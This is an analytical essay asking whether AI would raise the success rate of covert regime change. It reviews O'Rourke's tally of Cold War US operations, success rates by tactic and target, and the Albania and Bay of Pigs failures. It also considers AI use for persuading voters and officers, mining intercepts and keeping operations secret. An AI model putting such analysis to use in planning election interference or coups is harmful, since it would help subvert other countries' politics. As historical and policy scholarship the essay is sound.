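# Would AI make covert regime change and foreign political intervention succeed more often?

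## What covert regime change is and how success is judged

Covert regime change is an attempt by one state to replace the leaders or political system of another while hiding or denying its own part. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) counts 64 covert attempts by the United States between 1947 and 1989, and only six that used open military force. Most of the covert attempts failed. The Soviet Union, Britain and France also ran secret operations abroad, but most of what scholars know comes from American cases because American archives and congressional inquiries have released far more material.

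AI systems can now write, translate, converse and sift documents on a scale that no intelligence service could match with human staff. Whether that would make covert regime change and foreign political intervention succeed more often depends on why past operations failed and on what counts as success, which is hard to define.

### Covert action, regime change and electoral intervention

Covert regime change is a form of covert action, in which a state tries to change events abroad while hiding or denying its role. The US Congress wrote a definition of covert action into law in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The law covers activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends its role to stay hidden. It excludes ordinary intelligence collection,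 diplomacy and military work, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3093*. Stealing a foreign minister's letters is therefore espionage, but an agent who forges such letters and slips them to a newspaper is carrying out a covert action.

The American definition relies on plausible deniability, which means arranging an operation so that the sponsor can credibly deny its part. Other states have cared less about credible denial. According to *What constitutes successful covert action* (Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde, 2021), Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for both open and secret work, and they were more willing to tolerate denials that nobody believed.

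O'Rourke uses "regime" to mean either a state's leadership or its political institutions. Annexing a country is not regime change, because the target has to remain a state. Nor is secretly propping up a friendly ruler, which O'Rourke calls regime maintenance. Invading a country to topple its government is regime change, but it is overt because the invader acknowledges the force it uses. Open diplomacy (negotiation, sanctions, public threats) usually aims to change what a government does without replacing it.

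Partisan electoral intervention is a foreign power's attempt, open or secret, to help one side win an election. It partly overlaps with covert regime change. In the Italian election of 1948, the CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats and spread propaganda, some of it forged, while Washington openly tied future aid to a communist defeat. Although the Christian Democrats were already in government, O'Rourke counts the case as covert regime change, along with four others in which the United States helped a ruling party stay in office, reasoning that a free election is a scheduled opportunity to change the regime. That choice is debatable, and it affects any tally because helping a front-runner stay in office is much easier than removing a dictator.

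The line between open and secret action is also less clear in practice than in law. Cormac et al. report a working principle at the CIA that covert action must exploit conditions already present in the target country and accompany a wider diplomatic effort. An observer who looks only at the covert action will tend to credit it with the effects of those conditions and the diplomacy.

### The five tactics

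O'Rourke sorts covert regime changes by method:

- Assassination: killing the leader, as the United States repeatedly tried to do to Fidel Castro in the 1960s.
- Coups: encouraging or paying people inside the state, usually army officers, to seize power, as in South Vietnam in 1963.
- Armed dissidents: funding, training or arming local groups that fight their government, as in Afghanistan in the 1980s.
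- Election interference: secretly helping one party or candidate, as with American money for Eduardo Frei's presidential campaign in Chile in 1964.
- Backing democratic movements in authoritarian states: secretly supporting groups that press for a popular revolution, as with the Solidarity trade union in Poland.

Planners often combined the five methods. The campaign against Cuba included both plots to kill Castro and the Bay of Pigs landing by Cuban exiles. In Guatemala in 1954, the CIA armed a small rebel force whose main use was to frighten the president, Jacobo Árbenz, and his army. The methods have quite different requirements. An election campaign has to influence many people slightly, a coup has to persuade a few officers to turn against their government, and armed dissidents have to fight.

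### Why states act in secret

Secrecy lowers the odds of success, mainly because an operation big enough to win is hard to hide. American leaders knew the odds were low. Before the Guatemalan coup, CIA director Allen Dulles told President Eisenhower that it had about a one in five chance of success. Eisenhower replied that "the figure of 20 percent was persuasive" and that a promise of 90 percent would have made the decision harder. Richard Helms, a later director, noted "one in ten chance perhaps" at a meeting with President Nixon about Chile.

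O'Rourke's explanation is that secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but greatly reduces the burden on the intervening state, so an operation that will probably fail can still seem worth trying. Part of that burden is financial. She puts American spending on the Afghan resistance in the 1980s at about $6.6 billion, against nearly $21 billion for the open overthrow of the Taliban in 2001. A state that never admitted its part in wrecking a country also escapes the duty to rebuild it. In Afghanistan, rebuilding cost more than $763 billion within sixteen years of the invasion.

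Escalation was the greater worry wherever the Soviet Union was involved. Washington ruled out open force in Eastern Europe because a direct clash with Moscow could have started a world war. But most targets were far less dangerous. O'Rourke (2017) points out in *Article Review 76* that policymakers understood an invasion was more likely to succeed in Guatemala and Chile, but still judged the stakes too low to send troops.

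Governments also act covertly to protect their reputations. When Kissinger asked in 1970 what it would mean for action in Chile to backfire, Secretary of State William Rogers answered, "Getting caught doing something." The United States had praised free elections for decades and did not want to be seen undoing one. Deniability also lets a president try things that voters would never approve.

*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) records a discussion of O'Rourke's book in which Jenna Jordan, one of the contributors, asked O'Rourke why anyone would accept even a small cost for something that probably will not work. O'Rourke replied that a country as rich as the United States could afford many failures, particularly as most of the danger fell on the local people it backed. O'Rourke added that covert operations let leaders act against a threat without committing themselves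 to fight, and that small operations tended to grow once they had begun. The reply is plausible, and it makes success rates harder to interpret. If leaders will approve operations with a one-in-five chance of success, a low success rate may reflect their willingness to take inexpensive gambles as much as the difficulty of the work.

Some operations may not aim at the result scholars use to judge success. Diplomatic Courier's *The dark arts of statecraft*, a review of another book by Cormac, describes states that use covert action to buy time, and cases where exposure itself serves as a signal to a rival. An operation could therefore have satisfied the people who ordered it without toppling anyone.

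### Ways to judge success

The simplest measure of success is whether the side the intervener backed comes to power during the operation. O'Rourke finds this short-term success in 25 of the 64 covert cases, or 39 percent. Long-term success also requires the new government to last and to act as the intervener wanted. Another measure is whether the operation leaves the people of the target country better or worse off, though planners seldom include those people's welfare among their goals.

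Iran shows how much short-term and long-term success can differ. In August 1953 a joint American and British operation bribed officers, journalists and politicians and hired crowds to demonstrate. It met its short-term goal when the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, was arrested. The shah then ruled until the revolution of 1979, and his rule served American interests. But the coup also destroyed the secular opposition, discredited the monarchy and left many Iranians convinced that foreigners controlled everyone in public life. CIA officers who took part have said the years of stability were worth whatever came later, while critics trace later terrorism to the coup. Neither judgment can be tested, because no one can know what would have happened without it.

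To measure policy change across dozens of countries, O'Rourke uses proxies. She looks at militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force short of war) between the United States and the target in the years after the operation, and at whether the two countries' votes at the United Nations grew more alike. Jordan objected that the absence of a dispute does not show that the new government's preferences had changed. O'Rourke conceded this but defended the measures as fair indicators of relations between the two states. They seem good enough to detect a broad failure to improve relations, but not to judge any single case.

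Goals can be vague or change over time. A 1980 presidential order authorised covert action aimed at "resisting" Cuban-backed subversion in Honduras, but did not specify how much resistance would be enough. Officials who had first hoped to overthrow governments in Eastern Europe later spoke of making control of the region more burdensome for Moscow.

Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde take these difficulties further. They see success as a judgement that people make about an operation, never simply a property of it. They ask separately whether an operation met its objectives, whether the state went about it properly (for example, through approved channels and without leaks), and whether the political consequences were bearable. They define a covert action as successful when influential observers judge that it met its sponsors' goals, that judgement lasts, and few people criticise the methods or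 the aftermath.

Their evidence is the reputation of the CIA's "golden age", from 1947 to 1961. In Italy the party Washington favoured won, and Washington concluded that the CIA had saved the country. The agency's own historians, who have access to all the records, still disagree about whether the covert part of the American effort made any difference. The CIA's official history records that the operation in Guatemala seemed beyond saving when the government suddenly collapsed, and that the agency never found out why. CIA officers spread the story that President Árbenz had lost his nerve in the face of American propaganda, and planners reused the techniques in Cuba and elsewhere.

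The losing side also had reasons to accept exaggerated accounts of what covert operations achieved. The Italian left could blame its defeats on the CIA, and Iranian politicians from every faction could blame foreigners for the 1953 coup. Few people have an interest in doubting an operation's power when both its sponsor and its victims insist on it.

Cormac and colleagues conclude that the 39 percent figure seems more precise than it is. They are right about what causes a government to change and about the long-run value of an operation, so any claim that a particular broadcast or bribe brought down a government should be treated with caution. Their criticism applies less to the record of who held office. Castro outlasted every plot against him, and no account from Washington could have made that a short-term success. Whether the government changed is therefore still the most usable measure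 for comparing many operations, as long as nobody treats a change as proof that the intervener caused it.

### Informational and structural constraints

Whether AI could help an operation succeed depends on what stands in its way. A failed operation faced an informational constraint if it would have worked had its planners known everything and been able to speak persuasively to anyone. Otherwise it faced a structural constraint, such as the balance of armed force, that better knowledge, communication or persuasion would not have removed.

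For the question to be useful, speaking persuasively has to mean changing what people believe with the best available arguments and evidence. If it also meant making people act against everything they value, planners could persuade the palace guard to go home, and no constraint would count as structural.

In a hypothetical case, a large state wants to remove the president of a smaller one, and its intelligence service recruits a colonel to seize the capital. On the night of the coup, the colonel's troops find that the radio station has moved and the roads are blocked. A general across the river, who hates the president, stays in barracks because nobody has told him about the coup. By morning the colonel is in prison. If the general's tanks would have decided the outcome, the coup failed for lack of information, and planners who knew the general's views and could reach him would have succeeded.

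In a variation of this case, the president also has a separate guard that is larger and better armed than the colonel's and the general's forces combined. Its officers all come from the president's home district and would lose their posts, and perhaps their lives, under any successor. They already know this, and no argument will improve their situation. The constraint is structural, so even with perfect knowledge the planners could do no better than call off the attempt.

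A state can raise its success rate by attempting fewer operations, without succeeding more often. Suppose it makes ten attempts and four succeed. If better intelligence leads it to drop three that would have failed, its success rate rises from 40 to 57 percent, but it still has only four successes. The rate can also fall while the number of successes grows. If the same state made ten more attempts with poor odds and one succeeded, it would have five successes in twenty, a rate of 25 percent. Jon Lindsay, writing alongside Rovner and colleagues, suspects that cheaper technology will bring more attempts at influence but less influence, because low costs attract states that are not very committed.

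AI might be used in such operations in three ways. It could persuade people, from voters reading a post to an officer in a long private conversation. It could also analyse intelligence, for example by finding a discontented general in intercepts that nobody has had time to read. Both of these uses bear directly on informational constraints. Third, it could do staff work such as drafting plans, keeping accounts, running false identities and tracking supplies. That saves money, and it could also reduce the number of people who have to know the secret, a limit that the test would class as structural. AI staff work would not, however, give the colonel more tanks.

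## How often covert regime change has worked

The 39 percent success rate for American operations comes from a list of cases that O'Rourke assembled from government archives. Several of her choices in building the list raise or lower that rate, and some also affect estimates of how much difference better information could have made.

### How the list was built

O'Rourke did her research in the US National Archives, several presidential libraries and the National Security Archive, a private collection of declassified documents. She counted a case only when at least three primary documents indicated that the United States had secretly tried to overthrow the government. She separately listed coups that people often blame on the CIA although the documents suggest it took no active part, such as those in Greece in 1967 and Argentina in 1976. She does not count these as attempts, even though American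 officials may have known the plotters or heard that a coup was coming, and the plotters may have guessed that Washington would support them afterwards.

Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, note that researchers disagree about how much involvement makes a case an American-backed attempt. The largest earlier academic list, which Daniel Berger and three co-authors published in 2013, leaves out failures and relies on secondary sources. It has 26 cases in which the CIA installed a new leader. O'Rourke disagrees about seven of them because she found no evidence that Washington had actively promoted the change. Adding those seven to her own list as successes would raise its success rate from 39 to 45 percent.

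She counts each campaign against a country as one case, however many plots it contained. The United States encouraged three coups in quick succession in Guatemala in 1954, and she records one success. She also records one success for Chile from 1962 to 1973, although Salvador Allende, whom Washington opposed, won the presidency in 1970 and held it until the coup three years later. Counting each plot separately would probably lower the success rate.

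The same rule has the opposite effect in Eastern Europe. In 1949 the United States began backing armed anti-communists across the Soviet republics and satellite states. The list records this as thirteen failures because it covered thirteen territories, although it was one policy using one method against one opponent. Counting it as a single campaign would make the record 25 successes in 52, or 48 percent. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a success rate that changes by nine points when the cases are regrouped is weak evidence on its own.

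The 66 percent success rate for overt regime change is even less reliable, because it comes from only six cases. Open force succeeded in Lebanon in 1958, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and failed in North Korea in 1950 and Libya in 1986. One different result would have made the rate 50 or 83 percent. American leaders also used open force only when they expected a quick and decisive victory, so the gap between 39 and 66 percent reflects the choice of targets as well as the disadvantages of secrecy.

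### Results by tactic

Success varied far more between tactics than between covert and overt action. The counts are O'Rourke's, for short-term success.

| Tactic | Times used | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Coups | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Election interference | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Democratic movements | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All tactics | 75 | 29 | 39% |

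The 64 operations include 75 uses of tactics because planners often tried several against the same government. Four successful operations count twice. For example, Guatemala appears under both coups and armed dissidents, and Chile appears under both coups and elections.

None of the assassination plots worked. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic and Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam both died in coups that the United States had backed, but Washington had not explicitly approved either killing. One of the four failed coups was a plan against Syria in the 1950s that the United States and Britain dropped before carrying it out. Six of seven coups against democracies succeeded, compared with three of six against authoritarian governments.

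Supporting armed dissidents was the most common tactic and the least successful of those used often. It succeeded four times, but in Guatemala and Nicaragua the United States also used other methods. That leaves Chad and Afghanistan as the only countries where support for rebels alone brought a change of government. Afghanistan is a doubtful success because O'Rourke dates the operation from 1979 to 1989, the year Soviet troops left, but the government they had been defending held Kabul until April 1992.

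The CIA reached a similar view of its own record. In 2014 the New York Times reported on an internal review of the agency's past efforts to arm rebels. According to Just Security's *CIA Report*, the reviewers found that these efforts had done little to settle conflicts, and even less when no Americans supported the rebels on the ground. Smithsonian Magazine's *"Arming the Rebels" Has Pretty Much Never Worked* reports one exception. The reviewers had access to classified records and no obvious motive to make the agency look bad. Their finding supports O'Rourke's low figure, but it isn't a separate sample because they judged many of the same wars.

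### Results by target

The target's place in the Cold War made about as much difference as the tactic. Operations succeeded in 3 of 29 cases against Soviet allies (10.3 percent), 6 of 14 against non-aligned states (42.9 percent) and 16 of 23 against US allies (69.6 percent). The cases total 66 because O'Rourke counts Cuba and Nicaragua twice, once before and once after each moved into the Soviet camp.

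If allegiance made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. That calculation treats the thirteen Eastern European failures as independent, which they were not. Counting them as one failure raises the success rate against Soviet allies to 3 of 17, or 18 percent, still far below the other two groups.

O'Rourke explains the pattern by who backed each government. In the Soviet bloc, American-backed groups faced Soviet troops and police, and Washington could not send enough help to matter without risking war. As early as 1952, State Department planners doubted that resistance in Eastern Europe could exist outside people's minds. In non-aligned countries, Moscow was usually backing the other side in secret, under the same limits, and the two efforts tended to cancel each other out. In countries allied with the United States, American officers could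 travel freely and meet politicians without attracting the attention of the security services, and the Soviet Union had little presence. Many of these targets were also tiny compared with the United States. In the Western Hemisphere, the American military was on average 217 times as large as the target's.

Most of this is structural. More information about Polish dissidents in 1950 would not have removed the Red Army. But part of the advantage in allied countries was access, because planners could meet people and learn who wanted what. Planners therefore had the best information where they also had the most power, so it is hard to tell from their record which of the two produced the successes.

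### The statistical model

Tactic, allegiance and type of government are correlated, so O'Rourke used a probit model to separate their effects. A probit model estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the American-backed side took power, while holding the others constant. She ran four versions. The first included the five tactics. The second included eight characteristics of the target: how democratic it was, its material power, its political instability, its income per head, whether it was in a civil war, its ethnic and linguistic divisions, whether it was allied with Washington, and whether it was allied with Moscow. The third included all thirteen variables, and the fourth tested each one alone.

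When the model included only tactics, using armed dissidents clearly lowered the chance of success and interfering in elections raised it. The evidence that coups helped was weaker. When it included only the target's characteristics, success was more likely in democracies and American allies and less likely in richer countries. When O'Rourke included all thirteen variables together, only the negative effect of armed dissidents remained statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the usual standards.

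The other effects may still be real. Thirteen variables are a lot to estimate from 64 cases, of which 25 were successes. The variables also overlap. A state can interfere in elections only where there are elections, and the countries that held them were mostly American allies or non-aligned. Against single-party Soviet allies, planners mostly had to rely on armed dissidents. Separating the effect of a tactic from the effect of its usual target requires cases in which one occurs without the other, and there were few during the Cold War.

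A few countries can also change a result. O'Rourke expected powerful states to be harder to change, but in the second version of the model material power made no detectable difference. When she removed the elections in France, Italy and Japan, three strong states where the American-backed parties won, power became a significant obstacle. The effect of income also varies. It is negative in the second version but positive, though not significant, when income is tested alone.

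A rough comparison suggests that armed dissidents did not fail only because planners used them against the Soviet bloc. In the operations O'Rourke classes as offensive, which targeted the Soviet Union and its allies, armed dissidents succeeded in 2 of 22 efforts. In her other two classes, which cover countries that might drift towards Moscow and countries in America's own region, they succeeded in 2 of 15. (These add up to 37 because Cuba and Nicaragua again appear twice.) Some of the targets in those 15 efforts also had Soviet help, and the numbers are small, but rebels did badly almost everywhere. In Haiti, the United States used them twice against a weak government and failed both times.

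*The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, counts the US agencies involved in planning each of 66 covert regime-change operations and finds that operations with a moderate number did best. Planning by too few agencies lacked expertise, while involving too many caused delay and confusion. If that is right, some failures came from poor planning, which is closer to an informational constraint than to a structural one. But the number of agencies was not random. Hard and prominent targets such as Cuba probably drew in more of them, which would make failure more common in operations with many agencies even if the crowded planning did not cause it.

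### Doubts about the record

O'Rourke thinks the worry that her data leave out the best operations because they stayed secret is overstated. Government agencies compiled internal histories of covert action at several points. One of them, a 1973 collection of potentially incriminating activities known as the "Family Jewels", contained no case that she had missed, and several people who had planned operations told her that her list was complete. She suspects that any missing cases are small failures, which would make the true success rate even lower.

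That last claim is open to question. An embarrassing failure tends to leave a trail of complaints, inquiries and angry exiles, but a modest payment to a party that then wins its election may leave no trail, and may not have seemed incriminating enough for anyone to report in 1973. Of the three plausible but unconfirmed examples she names, two are elections in the Philippines and Greece in the 1950s, and the third is a coup plot in Iraq in the early 1960s. Even so, it would take fourteen unknown successes, and no unknown failures, to bring the success rate up to 50 percent.

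The choice of targets is harder to correct for. According to O'Rourke, the United States attempted regime change only where it could find a plausible replacement for the government, and the local opposition largely determined which tactics were available. The 69 percent success rate for coups therefore comes from countries that already had officers willing to act, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if an intervener tried to start a coup in a country picked at random.

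The United States also took on targets where it had almost no chance of success. Ryan Grauer, a reviewer in the roundtable by Rovner and colleagues, points out that the first eighteen offensive operations all relied on dissidents and all failed. Experience did not improve the results. Of the sixteen covert operations that the United States began in the last decade of the Cold War, six succeeded (38 percent). By then planners had thirty years of evidence about armed dissidents, and they still used them in nine of the sixteen. Better forecasts of an operation's chances will not prevent many failures if leaders are willing to attempt operations that will probably fail.

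Some of the successes may owe little to the operation. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties that the CIA funded already had a steady lead in the polls. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, had more than nine million members before covert American aid began. The other successful democratic movements, in the Philippines, Chile and Nicaragua, came to power between 1986 and 1990, when authoritarian governments were falling in many countries and the Soviet Union was cutting its commitments abroad. O'Rourke's list counts Italy twice, so these cases make up eight successes, four with established parties and four with democratic movements. If all eight would have happened without American help, covert action produced at most 17 successes in 64 operations, or 27 percent. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have, but the 39 percent success rate is better read as an upper estimate of what the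 operations achieved than as a midpoint.

Finally, the list covers only American operations during the Cold War. O'Rourke chose that period partly because the international system stayed fairly constant, which makes the cases easier to compare with each other but harder to apply to the present. Coups seem to have become less successful even within the period. The last successful American-backed coup was in 1973, and O'Rourke suggests that governments in poorer countries had become strong enough to resist. She cites a study by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne of coups worldwide from 1950 to 2010, which found that 48 percent succeeded overall and that the success rate fell between 1980 and the end of the century.

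Her book has no comparable count for the years after 1989, though it describes individual cases. In Libya in 2011 the United States combined covert help for the opposition with open force, so Muammar Qaddafi's fall does not test covert action alone. Syria is a better test. Barack Obama began a CIA programme to arm factions of the Free Syrian Army in 2013, and DW's *Trump scraps CIA plan to arm Syrian rebels* describes its end under the next president, with Bashar al-Assad still in power. Assad fell in December 2024, but Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that Washington had listed as a terrorist organisation, led the final offensive. By O'Rourke's test the CIA programme failed.

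Evidence from other countries is thinner. Dov Levin's data on partisan electoral interventions include Soviet and Russian ones, but elections were also the easiest setting for the United States. Older cases, such as the roughly two hundred assassinations that the Republic of Venice planned or attempted abroad between 1415 and 1525, don't provide a usable success rate. For the Soviet Union, the closest thing to a success rate is O'Rourke's remark that the two superpowers had roughly equal success when they competed in the developing world. This evidence gives no reason to think that other states had found a better method, though a small state intervening in a neighboring country might do better or worse than a superpower intervening around the world.

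### The most that better information could have added

Of the tactics in the table, coups and elections depend most directly on finding the right people and winning them over. Four coups and four election efforts failed. If perfect intelligence and the most persuasive messages possible had turned all eight into successes, the total would have risen from 29 to 37 successes in 75 uses of a tactic, or 49 percent.

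Counting by operation instead of by tactic gives almost the same result. The eight failures belong to seven operations, because the United States tried both methods in Indonesia. If all seven had succeeded, the total would be 32 of 64, or half. If better information had turned only half of the failed coups and elections into successes, the success rate by tactic would be 33 of 75, or 44 percent.

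The success rate of covert regime change cannot go much higher because 31 of the 46 failures involved armed dissidents. To match the 66 percent rate of overt regime change, every coup and election operation would have had to succeed, and armed dissidents would have had to win 13 more times, over three times as many victories as they won in the entire Cold War.

This ceiling is too low if information could have saved some of those rebels. A warning that the target's security service had agents in a resistance group would certainly have helped the people the CIA sent to join it, though it would more often have given planners a reason to stay away than a way to win. The ceiling is too high if some coups and election interventions would have failed anyway, as several probably would have. The failed coups include one against Qaddafi, who had good reason to keep disloyal officers away from weapons.

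The calculation also assumes that the mix of tactics stays the same. If the United States had never used armed dissidents, its other tactics would have succeeded 25 times in 40, or 63 percent, even though none of them worked any better. A state that used AI to identify and avoid hopeless rebellions could therefore have a much higher success rate while toppling slightly fewer governments than before.

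### More attempts at a lower rate

AI could also change the number of attempts. If cheaper translation, analysis and staff work let states try another 75 times, the extra attempts might go to targets that earlier planners would have passed over. Assume that they therefore succeed only 20 percent of the time, about half the historical rate. They would still raise the number of successes by about half, from 29 to 44, while the success rate across all 150 attempts would fall to 29 percent.

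In the roundtable by Rovner and colleagues, Jon Lindsay expects more attempts but less influence, which would then be true of the average attempt but not of the total. More attempts would also raise the total number of successes faster than better attempts would. Perfecting every coup and election effort would have added 8 successes. The 75 extra attempts would add more than that if they succeeded more than 11 percent of the time, which is the success rate of armed dissidents. But if 20 percent of the extra attempts succeeded, failures would rise from 46 to 106, and each failure would leave in place a government that may know who tried to remove it.

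If staff and money have been the main limits on covert operations, making them cheaper should lead to more attempts. But Nedal and Schramm argue that US presidents approved fewer operations when members of Congress were paying attention to covert action, because attention raised the political risk and the chance of exposure. New US operations peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to a low point in the mid-to-late 1970s and rose again under Ronald Reagan. The fall began before Congress reformed intelligence oversight in the 1970s, and the rise came while many of the new rules were still in force. Cheaper tools do not lower the political risk of congressional attention, although governments whose legislatures do not question covert action do not face that risk.

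Suitable targets are also limited. Each extra attempt needs a country with a rival leader or party capable of governing, and the United States often struggled to find one. Some of the extra attempts would also work against each other. In the non-aligned states of the Cold War, secret American and Soviet support tended to cancel out, and a tool cheap enough to let one state double its attempts would also be available to its rivals.

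## Knowing the target country

A state that wants to secretly replace a foreign government has to learn things that government works hard to hide. Planners need to know who opposes the rulers, which of those people would fight, and what army officers think in private. They also need to know how much the target's security service has found out about the operation, because police who know where agents will land can arrest them on arrival.

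The estimate of what better information could have added to the American record assumed that it would not have saved armed dissidents. We can check that assumption against Albania and the Bay of Pigs, because officials wrote candid internal reviews of both while events were fresh, and those reviews are now public.

### Albania

In June 1949 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, agreed to overthrow Albania's communist leader, Enver Hoxha. According to the CIA's *Project BGFIEND Report* (1951), the agencies planned to train about 1,000 armed exiles and send them in as a "shock force". A committee of exiled politicians would make the operation look Albanian and later form a provisional government.

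The planners first had to find out where resistance might gather, how loyal Hoxha's troops were and how many Soviet personnel were in Albania. They meant to send eighty men to find out, and the British landed thirty, in groups of five. The CIA's *Revaluation of Project BGFIEND*, a draft apparently from late 1949, records that fifteen fled to Greece, one group was still sending radio messages, and the rest were dead or presumed dead. The *Revaluation* calls the value of the mission "negligible" and concludes that Albanian police controls made such scouting impractical.

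In December 1949 the two governments lowered their aims to harassing Hoxha and building a skeleton resistance. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, had broken with Moscow, and officials feared that chaos in Albania would give the Soviet Union a pretext to move against him. In *Anglo-American Covert Action in Albania* (2024) the historian Stephen Long argues that, given these lower aims, the operation should not count as a bungled attempt at regime change. That fits the official aims, but as late as November 1951 the CIA wanted a pool of 500 trained men to lead an eventual revolution, and it still did not know who would join them.

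Between November 1950 and October 1951 the CIA sent ten teams, 39 men in all, into Albania. Thirteen got out to Greece and six to Yugoslavia. The Albanians captured four and killed nine. The agency presumed that the other seven were still operating, but it had radio contact with only four of them.

*Stay Out of the Regime Change Business* (Denison 2020) gives two examples of how little the planners knew. Anti-communist broadcasts went out at 4 p.m., although the government turned on the electricity only at 6 p.m., and some of the exiles had collaborated with the wartime fascist occupation, so they were unlikely to attract a following. The first example may be weaker evidence than it seems. *US Cold War Propaganda* (Cummings) dates the station's first broadcast to 10 p.m. on 18 September 1951, and by 1953 the station transmitted four times a day, so an afternoon programme would have been one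 of several. According to the CIA, it chose the three exile parties least tainted by extremism, all of which had taken part in the wartime resistance. By late 1951, though, it was considering letting in formerly pro-fascist groups because they seemed to have useful contacts inside the country.

Hoxha did have opponents. A CIA paper describes young men who fled to the mountains to join one team rather than report for military service. The team's leader reported that they could do little without weapons, ammunition and food, and the group grew so unwieldy that it took refuge in Yugoslavia after about eight months. Other teams claimed in 1952 to have set up networks of 100 to 300 people. CIA officers could not confirm this, and in the *Albanian Country Plan* (1954) they guessed that a resistance group consisted of five to twenty people in a village, usually with no link to the next village's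 group.

People usually blamed the losses on Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside MI6 who helped run the operation from Washington until spring 1951. *Secrets of the murderous Albanian betrayal now revealed*, a 1984 newspaper account of a book by Nicholas Bethell, describes three groups that the Americans dropped in July 1951, two months after London recalled Philby under suspicion. Security forces burned one group alive in a house and killed another as it landed. Plans that Philby knew before his recall might explain that summer's deaths, but not what happened two years later.

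In June 1953 the CIA parachuted new agents to a reception party from Apple Tree, a team already in Albania. According to the CIA's *Summary of 1953 Operations for VALUABLE* (1954; VALUABLE was the British code name), the agency learned the fate of one new team when Radio Tirana announced that all its members had died on landing. The Albanians had captured Apple Tree's radio operator and were using him to invite more agents. According to the notes to Valley's podcast *Stephen Long Drops Into 1949 Albania* (2026), the operator had broken his right arm escaping from prison and tapped out messages with his left hand as a warning. The CIA did not want to believe it, and nine more men went in. By Long's account, the Albanian service also had informants down to village level, and Italian naval intelligence had mapped the exile networks before the first agent crossed the border.

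The operation failed partly because its planners knew too little about Albania, especially its army. By November 1951 the CIA had decided that 1,000 men would be far too few and that a revolution would need a large part of the Albanian forces to change sides. It then proposed sending two officers from the exiled King Zog's staff on a six-week journey to find out which army officers might help. This was the operation's third year, and the CIA had needed that information before the first landing.

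In other respects the planners knew enough and went ahead anyway. The 1949 draft already assumed that Soviet and Yugoslav intelligence had learned of the operation. The country plan of May 1954 listed no operations under hostile control, past or suspected, four months after Radio Tirana had announced the capture or death of all but one of Apple Tree's members. (The entry may cover only operations still running.)

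Better knowledge would not have overcome the other obstacles. By the CIA's own estimate, Hoxha had removed every serious rival for the leadership. Washington would not supply arms on the scale the 1949 drafters thought necessary, because the State Department feared a wider war in the Balkans. Denison judges that the operation would have failed even without the betrayals, which is probably right for the operation as it stood. A well-informed CIA would have learned early that small teams could not start a revolt, and its best response would have been to stop sending them.

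### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's south coast. Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days and took nearly 1,200 prisoners. President Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to lead an inquiry, which reported in June. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, finished a much harsher internal survey that October, and the agency kept it secret until 1998.

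Taylor's committee named a shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause of the defeat at the Bay of Pigs. Castro's aircraft had sunk or driven off the supply ships. Those aircraft were still flying because a first air strike had missed them and Kennedy had cancelled a second, planned for the morning of the landing, to keep the American role deniable. The committee added that an operation of this size could not be kept deniable, and that by November 1960 officials should have either handed it to the military or abandoned it.

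Kirkpatrick asked why anyone had expected 1,400 men to defeat a regular army of around 30,000 and a militia of about 200,000. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had written in February 1961 that final success would depend on a sizeable uprising or more troops. Kirkpatrick found that the CIA had no evidence that Cubans would join the invaders in significant numbers, or that anyone controlled a resistance movement able to lead them. Richard Bissell, who had run the operation, and his staff replied that they lost the battle because the air strike was cancelled. They may be right about the battle, but even if the beachhead had lasted another week, the invasion would still have needed an uprising or American troops, and Kennedy had ruled out the troops.

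The Bay of Pigs planners missed some physical facts. Analysts studying aerial photographs mistook the coral off one beach for seaweed, and the reef tore up landing boats in the dark. The planners also underestimated the few jet trainers Castro had armed. Better photo analysis would have revealed the reef and perhaps the threat from the jets, and more men and ammunition would have reached the shore.

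The bigger mistakes were about things that people in Washington already knew. Intelligence analysts had judged in a December 1960 estimate that the opposition inside Cuba lacked the strength and coherence to threaten Castro. The CIA's own analysts could have applied that judgment to the invasion plan, but Bissell's side of the agency kept the plan so secret that it gave them no formal part in reviewing it. Kennedy believed that the men could escape into the Escambray mountains and fight as guerrillas if the landing failed. But after planners moved the landing site in March, those mountains were about eighty miles away, across a swamp, and most of the brigade had no guerrilla training.

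An accurate picture of Cuba would have been a reason to cancel the operation, as it was in Albania. AI might make such a picture easier to get in a secret operation, because a model can review the plan without another person learning of it. Kennedy's advisers might still have ignored an accurate picture, and some who had doubts kept quiet.

Public opinion was harder to judge than the army. A private American survey of about 1,000 people in Cuban cities in the spring of 1960 found that 86 percent supported the government. The planners could have discounted this result on the grounds that people who fear the police do not tell a stranger what they think.

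### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on that possibility, first in 1989 and then in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. He separates a person's private preference, what they would want if nobody were watching, from their public preference, what they show to others. Supporting the opposition in public becomes less risky as more people do it, while pretending to support a hated government damages a person's self-respect. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already openly oppose the government before they will join.

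Kuran's example has ten citizens, with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first citizen always protests, which puts the opposition at 10 percent. Nobody else will join until it reaches 20, so the country looks calm. But if the second citizen has a bad day at a government office and their threshold drops from 20 to 10, they join. The opposition is then at 20 percent, so the third citizen joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

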